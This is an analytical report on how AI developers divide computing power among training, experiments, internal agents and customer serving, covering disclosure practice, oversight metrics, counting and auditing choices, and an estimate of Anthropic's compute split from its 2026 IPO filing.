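# What an AI developer's compute split reveals about its research strategy

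## What a compute split is and who wants to see it

A compute split is the division of an AI developer's computing power among its uses over a stated period, such as a quarter or a year. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A large developer uses the same chips to train new models, test research ideas, run coding and research agents for its own staff, and serve customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments collect this breakdown in confidence, as one sign of how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Hardly any developers publish their split.

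The split is informative because chips are scarce. World AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and a few developers use a large part of the supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, puts OpenAI at roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Anthropic and Google even rent capacity from SpaceX, whose own AI arm competes with both. When chips are this scarce, using one to run a research agent means not using it to train models or serve users, so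 the split is a fair record of what a developer's managers thought worthwhile.

### One model, from first experiment to release

Long before a company settles the design of a flagship model, its researchers run experiments. They train small models to compare methods, repeat the promising trials at larger scale, and sometimes train whole models that the company never releases. They also use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is AI-written material for later training. This work is hard to classify because the chips are running a finished model, but the output is used to train a new one.

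The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, using many chips at once for weeks or months. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some developers count a separate "mid-training" stage between the two. The final training run is the pre-training and post-training that produce the released model, excluding all earlier trials.

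Staff then evaluate the model by testing its capabilities and risks. They may also use it in their own work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that researchers often do this before the public gets the model. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand training environments for future models. This is internal inference, which means running finished models for the developer's own purposes, mainly as coding and research agents. External serving begins at release, when customers and free users start using the model.

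Chan and colleagues use much the same categories in their proposed metric: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. A company has several models at different stages at once, so its split for a given quarter includes compute spent serving one model, training the next and running early experiments for a third.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM estimated the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trials of different training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The final pre-training run, the best-known stage, was therefore only a fifth of the total. These figures cover building one model, so they exclude the cost of serving customers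 and running any internal agents. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to final training runs.

### Money, chip-hours and FLOP

Compute is commonly measured in three units. Money is what the developer pays for computing, usually as rent. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of the arithmetic the chips perform.

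Converting between them requires a price and a utilisation rate, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload actually achieves. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The expression before the price gives chip-hours. Consider a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4 and the level at which the EU's AI Act places additional requirements on a model. On chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run takes about 9.4 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million. At 15% utilisation both numbers double, though the arithmetic performed is the same. (Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives "tens of millions of dollars" for a run of this size.)

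The choice of unit changes the split. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and hardware sits idle between trials. A developer that reports its split in money will therefore show a larger share for experiments than one that reports the same activity in FLOP.

### The readers of a disclosure

Regulators and auditors want to know how much of AI research AI systems now do. Toner and colleagues are concerned that automation could weaken people's ability to understand and control the research, and that faster progress would leave less time to respond to its results. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration is, but broadly agreed that one could happen inside companies with few outward signs until late. Toner and colleagues list the distribution of research spending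 among the indicators worth watching, and describe the evidence available to outsiders as patchy and voluntary. Auditors also have to check that reported figures are true, because companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues point out.

The public, and the journalists and academics who inform them, have broader interests, including how much energy and water AI uses. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen companies they scored disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. For most of these interests, a compute total would be about as useful as a split.

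Investors want to know how much revenue the compute brings in. Chips that serve customers earn money now, while chips that run experiments may pay off only through later models. Listing on a stock exchange can force a developer to disclose some of this publicly. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu called such documents their best source so far, and expected the next ones to come from the listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic.

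Rival developers would read the same pages for other reasons. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources relative to its competitors and the productivity of its research. Denain and Wu argue that if most research compute goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A detailed enough breakdown might suggest where to look for that answer, though a percentage for experiments does not give it away.

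Foreign intelligence services may also want to see a developer's compute split, though this is more of an inference, because Chan and colleagues discuss competitors and do not mention governments spying on developers. Stanford HAI finds that American models take more compute to train than Chinese ones, but warns that it cannot fully substantiate the recent comparison because American developers have not directly reported their figures. An intelligence service would find a reliable split very useful for settling that comparison or judging how soon a foreign company will finish its next system.

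A developer that discloses a number cannot control what each of these readers infers from it. Suppose a developer reports that internal inference rose from 5% to 15% of its compute in six months while the share for external serving stayed level. An overseer could take this as a warning that agents are quickly taking on research work, though not as proof, since Chan and colleagues caution that efficiency gains and market conditions also move compute between uses. A rival would learn that the company has agents it considers worth three times their former share of compute, that it gave up training or experiments to run them, and that it is betting on automated research. The rival could then reallocate its own chips to match. In this report, a figure's oversight value is the extent to which it answers the overseer's question, and its leakage is whatever a rival can infer beyond what that answer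 required.

### What developers publish now

Chan and colleagues state, without giving a source, that many frontier developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. This seems to conflict with the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies on what they disclose. That edition recorded several companies revealing their training FLOP and hardware for the first time. The two accounts are compatible if the largest developers stopped disclosing while smaller ones started, and later evidence fits that reading fairly well.

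The index's next edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, among them OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. It contains nine indicators on compute. Here is how the thirteen companies scored, according to Wan and colleagues:

| Companies | Share of the nine compute indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
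| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Even the 11% overstates how open the companies are about their compute. Nine companies named their compute provider and only nine scored any points, so the single point that Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned must be for that. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run and for the whole development effort. DeepSeek disclosed neither amount, but it satisfied the indicator on how a developer allocates compute among the teams building and releasing a model, which is the index's closest measure of a compute split.

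Some of this is a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The average overall score also fell, from 58 to about 41 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence because the index team replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. Stanford University (2025), presenting the results, called the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training compute and three other topics.

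More recent sources show little recovery. Stanford HAI, using data to February 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders could otherwise use these figures to calculate training compute. The main legal exception is the EU's AI Act, which, as Chan and colleagues note, requires some disclosure for the systems it covers.

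OpenAI has been more open about its total compute. According to Epoch AI, it is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures cover the whole fleet and don't show how the company divides it.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may deliberately keep quiet about it because they see it as a core competitive advantage. This is plausible, but it is conjecture about their motives. IBM and Writer show that a company can disclose all the compute information the index covers and stay in business. They are weaker evidence of how much disclosure would harm OpenAI or Google, because a rival has little to gain from knowing the budget of a $10 million model. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most opaque about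 the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

Outsiders can still estimate some of the compute that developers don't disclose. Epoch AI estimates training compute from hardware and running time, or from a model's architecture and the amount of data, and uses benchmark performance when it has neither. Its estimates of total capacity are usable but wide. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. From reported figures, it also estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference for its products. Finer divisions are harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues expect public estimates based on spending to miss the details of how developers use their compute, which include how much goes to internal research agents.

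## Deciding which oversight question the figures must answer

Anyone designing a disclosure should settle the question first and ask for numbers second. A figure that answers no oversight question is pure leakage. Proposals for overseeing AI developers raise four main questions, and each needs a different fraction:

| Oversight question | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research do AI systems now do? | Internal inference used for research | External serving in the same period |
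| Is the developer keeping a promise to slow or redirect research? | Compute used for the restricted activity | The amount it used when it made the promise |
| How much compute goes to safety work? | Compute used for safety research and testing | All research and development compute |
| When should internal use trigger an audit? | Research use of internal models this period | The same use last period, or a fixed limit |

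Chan and colleagues propose the comparison with external serving. The other denominators are less standard, and the reason to use each is that the obvious alternative is flawed. None of the four questions requires a full breakdown of a developer's compute.

### How much of the research AI systems do

Two of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose concern how a developer divides its compute and money. Metric 12 is the seven-way compute split described earlier, measured in FLOP. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so a rise in internal inference is by itself only weak evidence of research automation. Comparing it with external serving, which grows with the business, helps to separate automation from ordinary growth.

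Suppose a developer uses 5 units of compute for internal inference and 50 for external serving, a ratio of 10%. If the company doubles in size and nothing else changes, the figures become 10 and 100 and the ratio stays the same. If agents take over more research while customer demand holds steady, the figures might become 15 and 50, and the ratio triples to 30%. But the ratio can also rise without any change in research. If half the customers leave, the figures become 5 and 25, which is a ratio of 20%.

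Chan and colleagues' caution about market conditions applies here too, and they extend it to investors' demands. An efficiency gain that reduces the compute needed for all inference roughly cancels out of the ratio, but one confined to internal agents makes automation appear to fall even though the agents do as much work as before. Companies also organise research differently, so it is safer to compare a developer with its own past than to rank developers against each other. Internal inference also includes work outside research, such as drafting marketing copy or answering staff questions about expenses. Chan and colleagues suggest running a classifier over internal agent and chat logs to sort them by use.

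A harder problem is that a research agent's own inference may use much less compute than the experiments it launches. Metric 12 counts those experiments as experimentation whether a person or an agent designed them, so a developer could hand most of its experimental programme to agents with only a modest rise in internal inference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asks companies to share the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones. That ratio would reveal the shift, though experiments that a person and an agent designed together are hard to label.

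Metric 13 takes a different approach, using money:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

The total includes pay and other costs. As AI systems take over work from people, spending should move from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues rate this metric's sensitivity "Moderate", compared with "High" for Metric 12, because it shows the basic structure of spending without exposing capabilities or specific techniques. The metric is also easy to produce because companies already keep the accounts. Tax definitions of research and development could make those accounts comparable.

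Metric 13, the capital share, leaks less information but gives a weaker answer. A developer that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it adds $2 billion for a larger training run, the share rises to 83%, although no AI system has taken over any task. Chip prices and wasteful use of compute can also change the share. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside Metric 12 to distinguish training spending from inference spending, so an overseer who receives only Metric 13 will often see a rise without knowing its cause.

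Both figures describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI systems could do nearly all research tasks while one task left to humans, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of research. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Compute figures are therefore better for confirming a trend than for giving early warning.

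### Whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. IFP responded with a proposal to use careful analysis to identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, and to set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, doing safety research, or strengthening society's defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draft the thresholds and reallocation plans in advance, but it does not argue that present conditions justify pacing.

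To check such a promise, an overseer needs to know the amount of compute, because a share can fall while the activity grows. Suppose a developer uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for automated research when it promises to cut back. A year later it has 200 units and uses 40 for automated research. The share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the amount has risen by a third. AI compute has been growing fast enough that this could happen to a developer that wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The amount used at the date of the promise is a better baseline, although a ceiling fixed at that amount would still allow more research over time, as better methods get more out of each FLOP.

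An overseer would also want to know where the compute went. A developer that moves chips to external serving may be selling the same agents to other companies doing AI research. Those sales would count as serving customers, but the move might do little to slow the activity that worried the overseer.

IFP wants companies to publish compute breakdowns voluntarily and recommends against a legal mandate. It suggests five categories: pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, non-training research and development, and commercial inference. None of these isolates internal inference, so the compute used by research agents would presumably be counted with synthetic data under non-training research and development. IFP separately asks how AI usage for research is changing, but the breakdown alone could not show whether a developer had moved compute away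 from automated research, which is the goal of IFP's own pacing proposal.

IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable for two reasons. It argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably know the general technical facts already, so publishing them would change little. It also argues that the public interest in a particular company's activities outweighs their commercial sensitivity. This second argument accepts the leakage as justified, so it doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' "High" rating. But voluntary publication is a poor way to check a promise, since a developer can stop publishing in the quarter it breaks the promise.

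### How much compute goes to safety work

A percentage means little without counting rules, as the best-known promise of this kind shows. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. These people said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20%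 a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

The choice of total also matters a great deal. "Secured to date" fixes it at July 2023, but OpenAI's fleet then grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If 0.2 gigawatts is a fair stand-in for the original total, a fifth of it is 0.04 gigawatts, or only about 2% of the fleet two years later. (The original total would be larger if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

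Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If it was 2% of a fleet that had doubled since the pledge, the team would have been using 4% of the original total. That is a fifth of what "20% each year" requires, but close to what "5% a year" requires.

The numerator was equally unclear. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company. Based on the reports, OpenAI probably broke the pledge as most people would have understood it, though the sources are anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Even an auditor with every job record would have had to choose a definition before judging whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

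A better safety figure would use research and development compute as its denominator. If the denominator were all of the developer's compute, a surge of new customers would lower the safety share without any change in research priorities. The figure should also convert hours on old and new chips to a common unit, since an hour on the oldest hardware provides much less computation than an hour on the newest.

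That leaves the question of what counts as safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) address it for a different purpose, which is to decide whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes that regulators count nearly all the compute behind a model, but exempt work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. Because developers may present ordinary research as safety research, the paper would require a rigorous justification that an auditor could check.

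The same test would work for a safety share, but it would exclude any technique for controlling powerful models that also makes them more useful to customers. Reporting such mixed work separately would avoid both undercounting safety work and letting a developer claim most of its post-training as safety work.

### When internal use should trigger an audit

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) lists 15 things that developers should disclose about models they use internally. It focuses on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. A model that does this work counts as internally deployed even if the public can use it too.

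Only one of the 15 items concerns compute. It is the proportion of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. This figure differs from Chan and colleagues' comparison of internal and external use, and its definition needs to be more precise. At one point Charnock and colleagues contrast internally deployed models with "public models", but by their own definition a public model that researchers use for privileged tasks is internally deployed. A developer whose researchers all work with a released model could therefore report nearly 100% or nearly 0%. The regulator has to decide whether the figure should depend on the task or on the model's release status.

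Charnock and colleagues leave compute out of the four disclosures they would prioritise, which they chose for high benefit and low risk to companies:

- which worrying model behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures protect internal use
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

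One concern is that news of a large shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automation. If even a high-level summary would have this effect, one proposal is to keep the figure in confidential reports.

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. They leave the definition of "significantly" for future work but mention the option of requiring a new report when something invalidates the developer's last safety case, its documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

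Compute would make a poor trigger by itself. A new model with access to the training pipeline could do serious damage on its first day with hardly any compute. Doubling the amount of routine coding done by a familiar model, on the other hand, might add little risk. Several items on Charnock and colleagues' list relate more directly to the danger, including how long models work without human steering and how much of their output people review. Compute is more useful as a backstop. If research inference doubles and the developer has reported no significant change, the regulator has good reason to ask why. This use requires only a limit and an alert when the developer crosses it.

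### Counting choices that change the answer

The gap between a split in money and one in FLOP affects internal inference as well as experiments. Take a developer that pays the same price for every chip-hour and divides its research compute like this:

| Use | Utilisation | Share of chip-hours and money | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Experiments | 20% | 30% | 24% |
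| Internal inference | 10% | 30% | 12% |

The utilisation figures are invented, but text generation usually does achieve lower utilisation than training, because the chips spend much of their time moving data. Internal agents occupied nearly a third of the chips but accounted for only an eighth of the FLOP, so an overseer reading the FLOP column would underestimate their share of the compute. Chan and colleagues specify FLOP for Metric 12, but chip-hours, adjusted for chip type, seem better for judging automation because they measure the chip time the developer gave up to run its agents.

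Even developers who all report FLOP may count different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body, accepts two methods for a training run. A developer can calculate the operations from the model's design, or multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed, which ignores utilisation. A developer that applied the peak-speed method to the whole split above would report internal inference as 30% of FLOP, while another doing the same work could correctly report 12%.

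The Frontier Model Forum also advises leaving out discarded versions of a model and operations that chips repeat to save memory, since neither adds to the final model's capability. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers hide much of the development process. They point to DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that helped to train V3. The exclusions make some sense for estimating what one model can do, but they make none for a compute split, which has to account for all the work the chips did.

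Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the model's attempts at each task are themselves inference. Suppose a training run uses 30 units of compute, 80% of it on attempts, while research agents use another 5. Internal inference is then 29 units (24 + 5) if we count by what the chips are doing, but 5 if we count by purpose. Counting by purpose is better for judging automation, since the attempts exist to train the model. It becomes harder when a developer saves its agents' real work and trains on it later, so each job should be counted by its purpose when it started.

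Existing proposals disagree about where synthetic data belongs. Charnock and colleagues treat generating it as a task for internally deployed models, IFP puts it under non-training research, and Casper and colleagues count creating a dataset as part of developing the model. Chan and colleagues do not assign it to any of their seven uses. Reporting it on a separate line would stop developers from moving it between training and internal inference. Synthetic data also affects Metric 13. Casper and colleagues observe that machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and uses none. A developer that replaces paid writers with synthetic data will therefore show a higher capital share, even if its researchers work as before.

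The ratio of internal to external inference depends on whether free users count as external use. If a developer uses 10 units of inference internally, 40 for paying customers and 40 for free users, the ratio is 12.5% if free users count and 25% if they don't. They should count, because the ratio is meant to correct for the size of the business, which includes free users. Whichever rule a regulator chooses, launching or closing a free service will change the ratio even if research stays the same.

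Shared chips are the hardest to divide. A developer may reserve 1,000 chips for customers, who keep them busy 60% of the time, and let research agents use them for another 25%. If the developer counts reservations, all 1,000 chips are classified as external serving and the agents' use is not recorded. If it counts the jobs that ran, the split is 60% external serving, 25% internal inference and 15% idle. The second method is more informative, provided that idle time is reported separately. Otherwise a developer can add it to whichever use it wants to look larger.

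### Relabelling and what an auditor would check

With choices like these, a developer can improve its figures without moving a single chip. In this invented example, the work stays the same for two quarters and only the labels change:

| Work | Share of chip-hours | Label in first quarter | Label in second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers and free users | 40% | External serving | External serving |
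| Final training run | 20% | Training | Training |
| Experiments on following instructions | 6% | Experiments | Safety work |
| Other experiments | 14% | Experiments | Experiments |
| Agents developing new models | 7% | Internal inference | Internal inference |
| Agents improving the customer service software | 3% | Internal inference | External serving |
| Generating synthetic data | 6% | Internal inference | Training |
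| Safety research and testing | 4% | Safety work | Safety work |

Internal inference falls from 40% of external serving in the first quarter (16 ÷ 40) to about 16% in the second (7 ÷ 43), while safety work rises from about 7% of research and development compute to about 18%. The developer could defend every new label, so relabeling is harder to punish than reporting a false number. A company that wanted to impress investors with its automation could relabel in the opposite direction.

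Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because laws such as California's SB 53 make them publish safety frameworks that regulators can later use against them. That seems optimistic, because developers can relabel compute without telling a lie that a written record would help to expose.

An auditor would first check that the categories, including idle time, add up to the chip-hours on the developer's cloud bills plus the capacity of the chips it owns. If they fall short, some work is missing. The auditor would then sample jobs and find out which team launched each one, what code it ran, whether it changed a model's weights, and who or what used the output. Chan and colleagues suggest that a classifier could tag jobs as staff submit them to the cluster, which would create a record to sample from. They expect that companies already track compute closely to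 control costs and plan, so most of the work would be sorting it.

The auditor would also need the developer's counting rules in writing. Casper and colleagues call for an itemised account that justifies each estimate and exemption. If the split is reported over many quarters, the developer should also recalculate earlier figures whenever it changes a rule. In the example above, the recalculated figures would show at once that nothing had moved. Reports should also cover the whole period. If a developer reports every 90 days but averages only the month before publication, as in Charnock and colleagues' compute item, about two months in three go unmeasured, and the developer can schedule its heaviest internal use for those months.

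Technical checks may eventually reduce the need to trust company records. IFP describes meters that infer the type of workload from a data centre's power draw, systems that re-run a small sample of jobs to confirm what they were, and AI inspectors that examine sensitive records, report only whether the developer complied, and then have their memory wiped. None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could make domestic enforcement work today without them. For now, an auditor's most useful tool is probably a legal right to see the job logs.

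## Reading the balance between research and products

Rivals can read the accounts of any developer that sells shares to the public, though they have no right to see its job logs. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, on 26 October 2026. An analyst can work out part of Anthropic's compute split from the spending lines in the prospectus, which is written for investors and doesn't state the split.

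The first version of the filing left the third quarter blank. Anthropic added it a week later in an amendment, the *S-1/A-1*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim statements are unaudited and that the quarterly tables now cover seven quarters. A rival can therefore follow the trend as well as see the figures for a single period.

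### From spending lines to a serving share

Press tables of the filing often place Anthropic's figures beside journalists' estimates. This one, based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), keeps them apart:

| Line | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
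| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Press estimate |

Cost of revenue is the accounting term for what a company spends to deliver its product to paying customers. For Anthropic that is mainly the cost of running Claude. Two short calculations produce the split:

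serving share ≤ cost of revenue ÷ total compute

research and internal use ≥ total compute − cost of revenue − highest plausible cost of free use

In the first half of 2026, the serving share was at most 27% of the total ($2.38 billion ÷ $8.95 billion). The remainder was at least $5.93 billion (8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64), or 66%. A year earlier, the serving share was at most 44% and the remainder at least 51%.

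The serving share is a ceiling because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute, such as customer support staff and payment fees. The true serving figure may therefore be lower than $2.38 billion but should not be higher.

Anthropic does not report the cost of free use, so it needs a separate upper bound. Tom's Hardware reports that all three of the company's main cost lines include compute, and the cost of free users probably falls under sales and marketing. The 2025 estimate is almost equal to that entire line, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) puts at $120 million. The line had reached $3.2 billion by 2026, mostly because fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion. That leaves about $0.5 billion for free users, advertising and sales staff together, so $0.64 billion is a generous upper bound for free use.

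Subtracting upper limits for two categories from a known total gives a minimum for everything else, and the true remainder could be well above it. If a tenth of cost of revenue were not compute and free use cost half the estimated maximum, then training, research and internal use would together come to about $6.5 billion, or 72% of the total.

The 27% also covers paying customers only. Adding free users raises the ceiling to 34% for 2026 and 49% for 2025. The ceiling falls from 2025 to 2026 whether or not free users are counted. Total compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, while cost of revenue rose by $1.4 billion. Roughly 70% of the additional spending seems to have gone to training, research and internal use. This is an estimate rather than a bound, because it compares two floors that may be wrong by different amounts.

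All of this depends on how Anthropic's accountants allocate compute costs. The company runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the accountants have to decide how to categorize each hour. If they counted idle capacity reserved for customers as a research expense, the serving ceiling would be too low. The split is also in dollars, so if customers' requests run disproportionately on expensive short-term chips, serving takes a smaller share of chip-hours than of spending.

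The bounds are consistent with earlier outside estimates. Epoch AI had used leaked figures reported by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which makes inference 40% of the total. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, later took a total of $7.3 billion for 2025 from the draft prospectus, so Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion was about 7% too low. A rival that had followed the press therefore knew the rough balance before the filing. The filing mainly gives rivals more reliable figures and shows the change since 2025.

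### The price of research in lost sales

The share of compute a developer gives to research is a much stronger signal of its strategy when customers are waiting for compute. Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has some reason to emphasise demand, but outside evidence supports the claim. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers hitting usage limits and suffering outages in April.

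If customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, Anthropic could have earned money by using some of its research chips to serve them. Research then cost Anthropic both the rent on the chips and the sales it gave up. A rival would want to know the size of those lost sales, because it indicates how much Anthropic's managers expected the research to be worth.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion and its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of cost. That is an average over everything it sold, and the next dollar spent on serving customers would almost certainly have earned less. Moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would therefore almost certainly have brought in less than $6.8 billion.

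One reason is that a company short of compute will try to serve its most valuable customers first. The remaining demand probably comes from people who would pay less, and Anthropic might have had to cut prices to sell much more, which would also reduce what it earned from existing customers. Some waiting customers would have paid nothing extra. The Indian Express (2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the half came from customers who pay by usage. But individual subscribers can pay a fixed monthly fee, and raising their limits uses more compute without adding to that month's revenue, although it may persuade them to stay.

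Anthropic also doesn't keep all of the revenue. Cloud companies that resell Claude take a fee, and their marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue in the first half, according to Hindustan Times. After partner fees and marketing, the average falls from $6.80 to about $5.50. (Non-compute items in cost of revenue pull the other way, since they make the revenue earned per dollar of serving compute somewhat higher than $6.80.)

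The time of day when experiments run also matters, because demand for a work tool is likely to peak in working hours. An experiment that ran overnight on otherwise idle chips took no capacity from customers.

A sensible company would also lose only so much in sales before renting more chips. Anthropic did rent more, with $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill, at prices it called significantly higher than those of its multi-year contracts. If this supply had been unlimited, keeping a chip for research would have cost Anthropic only the higher rent on a replacement. But it still reported unmet demand, so the supply was presumably limited or too slow to arrive. The cost of keeping a chip for research was therefore between the short-term rent and the full value of the lost sale.

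The third quarter offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware reports revenue of $2.08 per dollar of total compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. In the third quarter, the bill rose by about $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. If all the extra compute had served customers, each additional dollar spent serving them would have brought in $1.25. If 27% of it had, each would have brought in about $4.60. Both estimates are well below $6.80, but neither is a clean measurement because prices, models and demand changed in the same months.

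Even a low estimate supports the main inference. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. It had already paid for its research compute, so moving $1 billion of that compute to customers would have erased the loss if each dollar had earned about 70 cents after fees. Managers who accepted the loss while customers were waiting must have expected a lot from the research. A rival can infer this only about the last billion dollars or so of the $5.93 billion, because Anthropic could not have stopped all its research without soon having an outdated model to sell.

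A competitor with spare capacity and this information could offer Anthropic's customers higher usage limits, knowing that Anthropic would have to divert research compute or pay for expensive short-term rentals to match them.

### A long-term bet, weak demand or cheaper serving

Companies can have the same research share for very different reasons. One may hold back compute from customers as a long-term bet on better models. Another may have chips left over because too few people want its product, as small developers with little revenue often do. For example, Epoch AI's figures for Z.ai put research at about 95% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025. A third may need less compute for each customer, which shrinks the serving share even if sales are growing fast.

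Weak demand is a poor explanation for Anthropic. Its revenue grew fourteenfold between the two half-years, and it was renting extra chips at a premium. Growth slowed over the summer, but annualised revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to a later amendment reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

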